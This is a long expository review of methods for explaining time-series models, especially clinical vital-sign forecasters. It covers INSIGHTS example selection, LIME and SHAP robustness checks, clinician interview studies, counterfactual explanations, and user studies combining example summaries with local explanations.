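Selecting a few cases first makes such checks practical. Fan and colleagues advise against LIME and SHAP for clinical models, partly because explaining all 137,778 patients in their mortality data would take an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP. At those rates, six explanations take about 10 seconds with LIME and 47 with SHAP, so a hospital could easily repeat them. Fan and colleagues' other objection, that both methods are less faithful than integrated gradients, still applies.

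### Showing the main behaviours

Suppose models A and B make identical forecasts for every eventful window in the invented hospital. For the 950 quiet windows, model A correctly forecasts steady pressure, while model B always forecasts a sudden drop. Model B would raise 950 false alarms in 1,000 windows, making it useless on a ward.

INSIGHTS does not use the model when selecting windows, so it picks the same ones for A and B. If all six are eventful, the two models' forecasts are also identical, and the clinician cannot tell that one of the models is useless.

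Running a local explainer might reveal a difference between A and B by accident. If LIME replaces the falling part of a trace with average readings, the result looks like a quiet window, and A and B respond differently to it. Their LIME scores for the same six windows could then differ, but the clinician could not tell from those scores that B fails whenever a patient is stable.

The simplest remedy is to add some ordinary windows, and INSIGHTS has an option to include windows of median importance. One clinician interviewed by Eini Porat and colleagues said an example with no events could be informative. A single quiet window would reveal model B's fault, because B fails on all of them. But if B failed on only one quiet window in 20, a randomly chosen quiet window would have a 5% chance of revealing the fault, and a clinician would need to see 59 for a 95% chance.

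Scoring the forecasts is a better way to find such faults. The hospital could add a queue that ranks windows by forecast error, which would put B's false alarms at the top. If it also kept the event queues, the selection could still include successful forecasts.

Before the outcomes are known, the hospital could rank windows by how sharply the forecast departs from the recent trend. To choose between two forecasters, it could rank windows by the difference between their forecasts, which would immediately pick out the quiet windows. Ranking by error also tends to place windows that no model could have forecast near the top, such as those in which a sensor came loose, so the hospital would need to filter out impossible readings, as with the range score.

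### Applying an explanation to similar windows

A forecaster can predict two similar-looking falls for different reasons, and INSIGHTS may show only one of the falls. Still, there is some reason to expect similar windows to have similar explanations. Seppäläinen and colleagues developed ExplainReduce after noticing that this is often true where the model's function is smooth. But a forecaster's function may be least smooth around sudden events. If the forecaster treats pressures below 65 mmHg differently from those above, two windows that end at 64 and 66 mmHg could look almost identical and have quite different explanations.

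An explanation of one case should carry over to others most easily when the forecaster is simple. Kreuzer and colleagues examined six forecasters on ten datasets, in addition to a naive one that repeats the last value. In 24 of the 60 combinations, the forecast depended mainly on the last time step, so one explanation would describe most of what the model does. These models generally forecast poorly, with an average error only about 4% lower than the naive forecaster's. The patterns are averages over a dataset, so they could hide rare exceptions.

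The hospital can check whether an explanation carries over to other windows by using its local surrogate to predict the model's forecasts for them. Coverage here means the share of windows for which the surrogate comes within a chosen tolerance of the model's forecast. Suppose the surrogate for one sudden drop comes within 5 mmHg for 9 of the other 14 drops. Its coverage of those drops is 64%, and the clinician should see an explanation for at least one of the remaining five. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest a similar check for new cases. If a different surrogate fits a new patient better than the one that fits similar patients, or if none fits, the patient may be an outlier.

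This check needs a surrogate based on features that every window has, such as average pressure and slope, because LIME's on-off switches for the segments of one window can't produce a forecast for another. A good fit also doesn't prove that the reasons are the same. If heart rate rises whenever pressure falls, a surrogate based on either one might fit all the drops.

A more direct check is to explain some of the similar windows as well. For a large group, the hospital could draw 20 at random. If all 20 have the same main reasons as the selected window, the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the group differs. If it drew 60 and all of them matched, that limit would fall to about 5%. The sample should come from the whole group, because the closest neighbours are the most likely to share those reasons.

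### Showing how common each example is

INSIGHTS returns a set of windows without counting how many others are similar to each one. A clinician who sees two sudden drops, two slow rises and two quiet windows might conclude that a third of the forecaster's windows contain sudden drops, when only 1.5% do in the invented hospital.

The same mistake can distort a reader's impression of accuracy. Suppose the forecaster is off by 25 mmHg on every drop, 6 on every rise and 1 on every quiet window. Its average error is 10.7 mmHg over the six examples, but only 1.5 over all 995 windows without sensor faults. A clinician who judged the forecaster by the examples alone would overestimate its average error by a factor of about seven. The overall average can also mislead, because it does not show the errors of 25 mmHg during emergencies.

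A count beside each example can show how many windows it represents. A program can assign every window to the selected example it resembles most, then show the number of windows in each group and their average error. One drop might represent 9 windows and the other 6, while each quiet example represents several hundred. With 100,000 windows and six examples, this takes 600,000 comparisons.

The groups need a maximum distance, or the program will assign even a sensor fault to the nearest example. Windows beyond that distance should have their own count, labelled as not represented. The counts also depend on the distance measure. With dynamic time warping, a brief drop could represent many long ones unless the program limits how much it stretches time.

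### A procedure with checks

A hospital with 100,000 windows could combine these checks as follows. The numbers are starting points rather than tested thresholds.

1. Remove impossible readings, choose the utility functions and add a queue for forecast errors.
2. Select six windows from the queues and two of median importance. Assign the other windows to the example they resemble most, and count those that resemble none.
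3. Test each candidate explainer on 200 other windows, half of them eventful. Hide the segments with the highest scores, using readings from similar patients as replacements, and compare the effect with hiding random segments. Reject any explainer that does no better than random on the eventful windows.
4. Explain each selected window ten times with different random seeds and background data. Show only the scores that keep the same sign and roughly the same rank.
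5. Explain 20 random windows from each example's group. If more than four have different main reasons, split the group and add another example.
6. Show each example with its forecast, the actual outcome, the stable scores, the size of its group and the group's average error. Also report how many of the 20 explanations agreed and how many windows no example represents.

If every explainer fails the third step, the hospital should show the examples without explanations. Explanations that are no better than random could make a clinician more confident in a mistaken idea of how the model works.

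The procedure needs 440 explanations per explainer for eight examples. At the speeds Fan and colleagues measured, these would take about 12 minutes with LIME or an hour with SHAP. Explaining all 100,000 windows with SHAP would take nine days.

### Choosing cases from an overview

Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification*, built a system that works in the opposite order, explaining every case first. It uses up to nine attribution methods and ranks them by how much the classifier's performance changes when the system alters the time points they score highly. Users can include random scores as a baseline. The system then plots each explanation as a point in two dimensions, with similar explanations close together.

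Users pick cases from these plots, such as a misclassified series near the border between two clusters. They can inspect its scores, search for its nearest neighbours, or edit it to see whether the prediction changes. The system can also find a small edit that changes the predicted class, and it then plots the edited series beside the original.

Two signal-processing engineers gave feedback during development, using recordings of engine noise. They noticed that three attribution methods gave different scores for the same series. When they changed single time points with high scores, the prediction stayed the same, but it changed when they altered a whole region around one of those points. Without this test, an explanation that highlighted only those points would have misled them about what the classifier responded to.

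The overview shows some of what INSIGHTS leaves out. The classifier influences where each case appears, so two models that behave differently on quiet cases would probably produce different plots. Two series with similar shapes but different explanations can appear far apart, and the density of points roughly shows how common each kind of explanation is.

Its main disadvantages are the time it takes to explain every case and the work it leaves to the user. The engine dataset had 1,320 test series, far fewer than the hospital's 100,000 windows. Eight ways of drawing the plots, nine attribution methods and five other versions of the data could give users more than a hundred plots, although the system hides those with poorly separated clusters. That filter relies on class labels, which a forecaster doesn't have. A clinician could also overlook 15 sudden drops among thousands of points that a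 utility function would rank near the top.

A hospital could use a smaller version of the overview after selecting its examples. The procedure above already explains 160 windows from the examples' groups, and plotting those explanations would show which groups need to be split.

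## What users ask for alongside the examples

The procedure in the previous section assumes that clinicians want local explanations as well as examples. Eini Porat and colleagues interviewed three intensive-care clinicians, who did ask for both. In other studies, clinicians have often been less interested in explanations, especially when they were thinking about treating a patient rather than judging a model.

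### The INSIGHTS interviews

The clinicians assessed a model that forecasts heart rate, using examples from the eICU database. Each saw three summaries in random order: one from INSIGHTS, one from ProtoDash and one of randomly chosen windows. The charts also showed blood oxygen, breathing rate and mean arterial pressure as context. The interviewers first asked what the clinicians learned about the model from a single summary, then asked broader questions about all three, such as whether example summaries give a complete explanation.

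| Summary | What the clinicians noticed about the model | How they rated the examples |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHTS | How it handles oscillations, trends and sudden events, and a possible bias towards recent readings | All but one were informative |
| ProtoDash | Its caution and how it handles trends | Most were useful, but they overlapped |
| Random | Very little | One or two were informative |

Only one of the three clinicians suspected that the model relied too heavily on the last three time steps. This matched the model's decay parameter, which sets how quickly older readings lose their influence. If each reading counted half as much as the one after it, for instance, the last three would carry 87.5% of the weight. This is the most convincing result of the interviews, because the clinician worked out something about the model from a few examples and the researchers could check it.

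The order of the summaries also seemed to matter. One clinician saw the INSIGHTS summary first and learned nothing new from the other two. Those who started with ProtoDash or random examples noticed much more once they reached INSIGHTS. If they had just been learning from extra examples, the later summaries should have helped in either order. But with only three clinicians, this could reflect individual differences.

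All three summaries gave the clinicians the impression that the model was "good" and trustworthy, even though the random one told them very little. One use they suggested was to introduce a model to new users and help them decide how far to trust it, but the examples don't help with that decision if people trust the model whatever the examples show.

The clinicians also said the summaries could show where a model does well or badly, and one thought this would help in choosing between models. Another idea, from two interviews, was to show the next shift the most important moments in a patient's vital signs, which wouldn't require a forecaster.

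*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that handovers are a problem. In interviews with seven intensive-care doctors and nurses in Bristol, one doctor described how hard it is to return to the ward and work out the current problem of a patient who has been there a long time. A few well-chosen windows might help, but the clinicians also wanted the patient's history, care plan and appearance at the bedside, which vital signs don't show.

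When asked what was missing from the summaries, the INSIGHTS clinicians mentioned feature importance, an "importance heatmap" and the model's weights for a particular prediction. A heatmap would colour each stretch of the trace by its attribution score. Weights are only readable in a simple model, and for a neural network the closest equivalent would be the coefficients of a local surrogate. A clinician who sees breathing rate charted next to a heart-rate forecast may assume that the model uses breathing rate, and any of these explanations could show whether it does.

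These requests are weak evidence that local explanations would help. Asking people whether a summary is complete invites them to name something missing, and the clinicians did not try any of the explanations they asked for. The first author, who also helped develop INSIGHTS, summarised the interview notes.

### What other clinicians want

The earlier study *Tell me something interesting*, by Eini-Porat and colleagues, found that what intensive-care clinicians need differs from what researchers usually build in which events a model predicts, how far ahead it predicts them, and how people evaluate and come to trust it. The clinicians' preferred timescales depended on what they could do with a prediction, and an explanation can't make up for a prediction that arrives too late to act on.

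Most clinicians say they want explanations when asked in general terms. In *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2025), a survey of 171 physicians about a planned tool for taking patients off continuous dialysis, 95.3% agreed that it was important to understand the criteria behind a prediction, and about 75% wanted the tool to show how certain it was. But the tool did not exist yet, so respondents could agree without giving anything up. A review, *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025), found that 14 of 16 qualitative articles stressed the importance of explaining a model's output after the fact. The review selected those articles because they were about explainability, so they can't show how clinicians rank explanations against other needs.

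Clinicians were less enthusiastic when shown a specific explanation. Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021), in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, showed ten primary care providers a prototype for choosing antidepressants. It predicted whether a patient would stop treatment early and charted the features behind the prediction. The providers generally found the chart unnecessary, and one could not see how it would change what they did. They had little time with each patient and wanted to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on clinical trials and colleagues' experience, instead of judging every prediction.

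Jacobs and colleagues therefore replaced the chart with a link to information about how the model had been validated. They also added suggested next steps for patients at high risk of stopping treatment, such as an earlier follow-up visit. Eight providers, four of them from the first study, tried the new version and liked the suggestions. But when the tool gave a high risk for a patient who seemed healthy, they wanted to know why. One asked whether the patient was likely to stop because of side effects or because the drug would not work. A feature attribution can't answer that, because it shows which features the model used, and a feature can help predict an outcome without causing it.

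These findings don't necessarily contradict the INSIGHTS interviews, because those clinicians were studying a model with no patient waiting, while the primary care providers were imagining a short appointment. Time also matters in hospitals. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), most clinicians interviewed about software that reads heart tracings did not need to know how it reached its decisions if it was highly accurate. They said emergencies left no time to think about a computer's reasoning.

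Intensive-care staff gave a similar account of when explanations are worth reading. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a model that warns of patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They found explanations most useful in complex or unfamiliar cases, and less important once they knew a tool well. A senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than experienced staff did. This analysis is more reliable than the INSIGHTS one because two researchers checked the coding and eight participants commented on the findings.

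Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two explanations of the same alert, each listing three main factors. In one case, the top factor in the first explanation was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second explanation omitted that sign. Most participants weren't very concerned as long as the alert was accurate, but every alert in the exercise was accurate. On a ward, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is right, and an implausible explanation might be their only warning that it is wrong.

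Clinicians who do want explanations tend to want more than a list of scores. Those in Bristol looked at trends more than single readings, and noted that a normal blood pressure for one patient can be abnormal for another. They asked for a short summary with more detail available on request, and preferred a list of supporting factors to an instruction. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends explaining how a patient's state changed over time, such as a six-hour decline in consciousness scores and not just the latest score. It also reports that clinicians expect to see both what drove one patient's prediction and which features matter in general. This gives some support for combining local explanations with a wider view of the model.

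Other requests have little to do with the model's calculations. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers using mock-ups of AI tools for choosing drug doses or placing students in courses. Participants wanted twelve kinds of information, and most often mentioned links to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines and research papers. A summary of blood-pressure forecasts might therefore show the unit's treatment thresholds on each chart.

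Showing more information can also narrow a clinician's thinking. One doctor in Bristol worried that if a system offered three options, they might not think of a fourth. Six examples could have the same effect if a clinician assumed they were all the ways the forecaster can behave. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians instead complained about having to read through irrelevant or unrealistic options.

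### Three meanings of "actionable"

Eini Porat and colleagues report that clinicians wanted context such as local explanations to make the summaries "more actionable", but don't specify who would act or what that person would do. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) object that the term is vague throughout research on explanations and that claims about actionability usually rest on researchers' intuition.

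In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) define an action more strictly, as a decision that people make because of what they learned about a model and would not have made otherwise. They judge research by how precisely it describes the action and how well it tests whether the action helps. By this standard, running a local explainer on six selected windows is a fairly precise proposal, but Eini Porat and colleagues have not tested whether it leads to better decisions.

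Mansi and colleagues define actions more broadly, to include changes in what people think. Of about 2,660 actions they counted in interviews, 82% were of this kind, such as understanding the model or considering other options. One doctor said information about the model's variables would make them trust it more, then added, "I know that's not an active verb." It makes sense to record understanding because it often comes before a decision, but greater trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

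A clinician deciding whether to rely on a forecast, a developer trying to improve the model, and a person who wants a different outcome each need a different kind of explanation to act on.

#### Relying on a forecast

A feature attribution is most useful to a clinician when it gives a reason to believe or doubt the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts a fall in blood pressure. If the highest attribution scores are on ten minutes when a sensor was loose, the clinician can disregard the forecast. If the scores are spread over a steady two-hour decline, the forecast deserves more attention. A heatmap drawn on the trace would show the difference at a glance, if the explainer is accurate on that window.

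Clinicians' ratings are a poor test of whether an explanation helps in this way. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to rate three types of explanation for predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. The clinicians preferred SHAP because it was simple. They also tended to rate explanations they found easier to understand as more helpful for making a proper decision.

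The clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions on average, although half of the predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. This result calls for caution because the five correct cases always came first, which may have built trust, and because "wrong" meant that the prediction differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, which was not necessarily the best decision. Still, a hospital would not have detected the problem from the clinicians' ratings.

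*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of clinical AI focus too much on whether people accept or reject an output. This is particularly relevant to forecasts, which don't recommend an action. One doctor in Bristol said an alert might prompt them to look for something they had missed, but they wouldn't act on the alert alone. An explanation could help clinicians decide what to check first. To measure this, a study would have to record what they examined and when, as well as whether they agreed with the forecast.

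#### Changing the model

A developer needs to know why the model makes a certain kind of error. If a forecasting model reacts late to slow declines, and attributions for those windows are high only on the last three readings, the developer could give older readings more weight and test whether the errors shrink. The developer uses the example summary to find the problem, the attributions to form a hypothesis about its cause, and the test to check that hypothesis. The developer should also compare the result with simpler remedies, such as training on more slow declines. Orgad and colleagues recommend such comparisons because researchers often compare explanation methods only with one another.

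Another option is to trace an error to the training data with *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues cite research that used them to find mislabelled examples, and a robotics study that identified harmful demonstrations and then got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original training data. For a blood-pressure forecaster, a developer might use influence functions to find that false alarms come from training windows in which a loose sensor looked like a real drop. The method generally requires access to the model's internals and training data, which a developer has but a hospital that bought the model may not.

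#### Getting a different outcome

A *counterfactual explanation* shows a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, give the example of a heart-rate trace that a model classifies as "at risk" but would have classified as normal if one spike had been slightly lower. Many methods look for the altered input x′ that minimises

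loss(f(x′), y′) + λ · cost(x, x′)

where x is the original input and y′ is the desired output. The first term is large if the model's output is still far from y′, the second is large if x′ is very different from x, and λ sets the balance between them.

Doctors and teachers in the study by Mansi and colleagues wanted to know how different inputs would change the tool's output. The primary care providers liked adding or removing a patient's symptoms to see how the recommended antidepressants changed. The person affected by a decision may want this information most. Someone refused a loan, for example, could learn what income would have been enough. Researchers call this *algorithmic recourse*, and Singh and colleagues designed a seven-question tool to assess whether people can act on the information they receive for this purpose.

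However, a change that alters the forecast may not help the patient. Suppose the forecaster from the first section's SHAP example, 0.7a + 0.3b, predicts blood pressure instead of heart rate. If the latest reading, a, is 60 mmHg and the one an hour earlier, b, is 70, the forecast is 63. The smallest change that would bring it up to 65 is raising the latest reading to 62.9. Changing only the earlier reading would require raising it to 76.7. The clinician can see from this that the forecast is close to the threshold and depends more on the latest reading, but not how to treat the patient. Nobody can change a past reading, and a badly placed sensor that read 3 mmHg too high would also raise the forecast above 65.

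Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining a prediction from recommending an action in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*. A recommendation needs to account for the action's effects. If a person with diabetes eats fewer carbohydrates at lunch, their later glucose readings will change too, so a method should work out those changes before running the model again. A forecaster trained on hospital records may not have learned such effects. If sicker patients are more likely to receive a drug that raises blood pressure, the model could associate the drug with low pressure, and a counterfactual might then suggest withholding it.

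Current methods are also unreliable as explanations. Chukwu and colleagues tested four of them on up to 100 series from each of four datasets. On one heartbeat dataset, the AB-CF method failed in 40 of 100 cases, while two others failed in 10. Many of the counterfactuals that did change the model's prediction stopped working when the researchers added random noise. Vital signs are noisy, so a counterfactual that depends on exact readings would be of little use on a ward.

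These methods are mostly for classifiers, and Schlegel and Seidl list forecasting as a topic for future work. A forecasting model has no class to switch, so someone would have to choose a target, such as keeping the forecast above 65 mmHg for the next two hours. In intensive care, the patient is often too ill to act on the result, so the clinician would have to act on it for them.

A simpler option is to use real windows. Some counterfactual methods for classifiers start by finding the most similar series that belongs to a different class. A hospital could similarly pair each window in an example summary with the most similar window whose forecast differed by, say, at least 10 mmHg. Both traces would come from real patients, so the model would not have to process an unrealistic input. But the two windows could differ in several ways, and the clinician would still need a local explanation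 to tell which difference changed the forecast.

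## Studies of people given both examples and local explanations

The INSIGHTS clinicians asked for local explanations but did not see any. Other researchers have given people examples and local explanations together. To measure the effect of each, a study needs four groups, which see either well-chosen or ordinary examples, with or without explanations. Two studies of computer agents used this design. The LIME paper's experiments used parts of it. A study of a sales forecaster compared LIME and SHAP explanations against no explanation, but did not test how to choose the examples.

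### The LIME experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two classifiers for the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. One was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". They trained the other after removing many of the misleading words by hand. The original was more accurate on held-back newsgroup messages (94.0% compared with 88.6%), so someone who compared the classifiers on those messages alone would have chosen it. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the original was right only 57.3% of the time, while the cleaned version was right 69.0% of the time.

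The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They knew the basics of religion but weren't experts in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with six words highlighted in each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

The task had four versions, each with 100 participants. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The messages were either random or chosen by a version of SP-LIME. Participants did better with the chosen messages than with random ones, and better with LIME than with the simpler method. Ribeiro and colleagues give the results in a chart. Grassal (2018), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, reads the chart as showing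 that 90% of participants picked the better classifier when they had LIME and chosen messages.

Every participant saw highlighted words, so this experiment shows that the choice of examples matters when people have explanations, but not what explanations add to the examples. It also doesn't test a front end, because SP-LIME explains every message before choosing which ones to show. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems, which is some indirect evidence that examples alone would not have been enough.

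In another experiment, participants improved the original classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each read ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then repeated the process for each of the ten new classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy rose on test web pages that the participants never saw, and it rose more with chosen messages than with random ones. By the end, participants had removed an average of 200 words with chosen messages and 157 with random ones. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes.

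A clinician might similarly notice that a forecasting model relies on readings from a loose blood-pressure sensor. Acting on this would be harder than deleting a word from every message, which a developer can do all at once, because the misleading readings come at a different time in each recording.

The LIME paper's last experiment is the closest to running a local explainer on a few selected examples. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to label any animal in front of snow a wolf. The 27 participants were graduate students and professors in machine learning and related fields. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The participants then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations,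 which showed the patches that influenced each prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible reason | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 people mentioned snow only after they had seen the explanations. Participants answered the same questions before and after seeing the explanations, and no group looked at the photographs again without them, so a second look may account for part of the change. The task also suited LIME because snow fills whole patches of a picture.

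Even so, the experiment shows that explanations can expose a bad reason behind a correct prediction, which examples alone usually can't. If all ten predictions had been correct, the explanations would still have highlighted the snow. A model that forecasts blood pressure can also be right for a bad reason, and a clinician who saw only a chart of its accurate forecast would have no cause for doubt.

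### Saliency maps on game clips

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first user study to combine the two kinds of explanation for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. The first received the game's usual rewards. The second was rewarded only for eating power pills, which briefly let Pac-Man eat the ghosts. The third received the usual rewards but lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

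Participants watched summaries of five clips per agent. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks important and varied moments, and others from random moments of play, where common situations were the most likely to appear. Huber and colleagues changed the importance score from the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions to the gap between those of the best and second best. This version of the game has nine actions, some of which do the same thing, and the agents tended to ignore a few of them. The lowest Q-values were therefore close to arbitrary, as Amir and Amir had warned they might be.

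Half of the participants saw the same clips with a *saliency map*, a green overlay on the parts of the screen that had influenced the agent's decision. The maps came from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the network's score for the chosen action and works backwards. It divides the score among the neurons in the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats this until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score:

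f(x) = Σ Rⱼ

Here f(x) is the score and Rⱼ is pixel j's share. The rule resembles SHAP's local accuracy without a baseline, but calculating the shares requires access to the network's internals.

Huber and colleagues had 133 participants, in four groups of 33 or 34, do two tasks. In one task, participants described each agent's strategy in writing and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it, such as ghosts or power pills. They gained points for correct objects and lost them for wrong ones. In the other, they compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them. The researchers excluded a few participants from each task for not watching enough of the videos.

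| Summary | Correct choices between agents | Object score, total for three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Ordinary clips with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without maps, choosing the clips well improved both the choices between agents (p = 0.014) and the object scores (p = 0.008). With maps, it improved the object scores even more (p = 0.00003) but did not significantly improve the choices between agents (p = 0.18). People who saw ordinary clips without maps did little better than chance at choosing an agent.

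Adding maps made no significant difference to either task. The two results closest to significance were for choices between agents when people saw ordinary clips (p = 0.062) and for written descriptions when they saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.088). Those descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without. Descriptions scored higher mainly because people noticed that the agents responded mostly to the area around Pac-Man. People who saw only clips were better at identifying what an agent was trying to eat than what information it used.

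These p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, to 0.12 and 0.18. One-sided tests can also miss harm. The object score for ordinary clips fell from 1.50 to 0.73 with maps, and the test for an improvement gave a p-value of 0.965. A test for a decline would have given about 0.035. With this many comparisons, the decline could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that adding an explanation can only help.

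The groups were also too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the maps' true effect on written descriptions were as large as the one observed, a study would need about 130 people per group, about four times as many as Huber and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test.

The participants' comments suggest why the maps did so little. Fewer than a third of their written justifications mentioned the green areas. One participant wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant." The overlay was hard to follow because it changed as the video played. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread across the screen, when it had not yet learned which parts mattered. A clinician could misread a heatmap in the same way, taking high scores all over a trace as a sign that the forecaster was thorough.

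### Reward bars on still images

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeated the four-group design with a local explanation that they expected to be easier to read. *Reward decomposition* divides an agent's Q-value into the parts that come from different kinds of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

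where Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of type c that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. The agent learns each part separately during training and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a driving agent can speed up or change lanes. If it speeds up, it expects 6 points for speed, 2 for later lane changes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane, a total of 9. If it changes lanes, it expects 2, 5 and 1, a total of 8, so it speeds up. A bar chart of these numbers would show that the agent chose to speed up because of the expected reward for speed, and that the decision was close. A saliency map might show only that the agent had responded to the car in front.

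The study used a simulated highway with four agents and Ms. Pac-Man with three. The agents had different preferences; one driving agent, for example, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. Participants saw eight scenes per agent for the highway and five for Pac-Man, chosen from the agent's play by HIGHLIGHTS (HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for Pac-Man) or at random. For each pair of rewards, they then said which one the agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent. After excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, the highway study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159.

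Groups with reward bars did better than groups without them in both the highway game (p between 0.014 and 0.018) and Pac-Man (p < 0.001). Without bars, people shown well-chosen scenes did better than people shown random scenes only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). When people had bars, choosing the scenes well made no significant difference in either game.

Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination may still help when an agent's preferences are close in strength, as with the driving agent that slightly preferred speed to lane changes and a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating normal pills. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

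| Group | Driving agent | Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS and bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Random scenes and bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS only | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random scenes only | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The results for the driving agent are better evidence for combining HIGHLIGHTS scenes with bars, because the group given both did best. But that group's 95% confidence interval, 0.41 to 0.69, overlaps the interval for the group given random scenes and bars, 0.34 to 0.54. For the Pac-Man agent, adding bars to HIGHLIGHTS scenes barely changed the results. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would give 0.33, and none of the four groups did better than that. Septon and colleagues report no significance tests for these two agents, which they chose from seven.

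The design also makes the bars' benefit hard to measure. People without bars watched short videos, while people with bars saw still images, because reading the bars takes time. The still images left out what happened before and after each scene, which should have made the task harder, but people could study them for as long as they liked. A group that saw still images without bars would have separated the effect of the bars from the effect of switching to still images.

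The questions also favoured the bars. For the Pac-Man agents, Septon and colleagues derived the correct answers partly from the Q-values, and the bars displayed Q-values. They acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. A test of local explanations for a forecaster could easily have the same flaw. If people were asked which channel contributed most to a forecast, and the explanation ranked the channels, they could answer correctly without learning anything about how the model would behave for the next patient.

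### Why the two studies disagree

Huber and colleagues found that the choice of examples mattered more than the local explanation, whereas Septon and colleagues found the opposite. Their different tasks partly explain the disagreement. To judge which agent plays better, people need to see the agents in situations where playing well makes a difference, which HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selects. But they can learn what an agent prefers by reading the bars in the local explanation for nearly any scene.

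Readers also have to infer more from the saliency maps than from the reward bars. A green area near a ghost shows that the ghost influenced the decision, but not whether the agent was chasing it or running away. The bars name each reward and give its size, and they show the numbers the agent uses to choose an action. The saliency maps were less closely tied to the decision, since Huber and colleagues found in their own checks that the maps hardly depended on which action they were meant to explain.

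The display may matter too, since one study showed its explanations on video and the other on still images. But video is unlikely to be the whole reason that the saliency maps did poorly. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that tested both saliency maps and reward decomposition on still images. In that experiment, reward decomposition significantly improved people's understanding of an agent, while the benefit of saliency maps was only close to significant (p = 0.086).

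A heatmap on a vital-sign trace is static, so a clinician can study it, but like a saliency map it shows where the model responded and not how. Signed scores would help by showing whether each stretch raised or lowered the forecast. A short label would also help, such as "falling pressure from 2 to 3 a.m. lowered the forecast by 8 mmHg". Huber and colleagues similarly planned to add text to their maps.

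### LIME and SHAP for a sales forecast

Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, tested LIME and SHAP on a model that predicted how many deals a Finnish consultancy would close in a given month. The model used five measures of sales activity, such as the number of client meetings, from that month and each of the three months before, for a total of 20 inputs. Each explanation showed the five most important inputs.

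Sixty people, mostly with university degrees, each saw ten forecasts. Twenty saw them with LIME, twenty with SHAP and twenty without an explanation. After each forecast, they answered a yes-or-no question about whether they understood it.

| Group | "Yes" answers out of 200 | Rating of the experience, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 86 | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 82 | 3.05 |
| No explanation | 7 | 3.95 |

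LIME and SHAP explanations each differed significantly from no explanation (p = 0.00008 and p = 0.001, respectively), and the two did about equally well (p = 0.867). Saluja and colleagues conclude that both methods greatly helped people understand the predictions.

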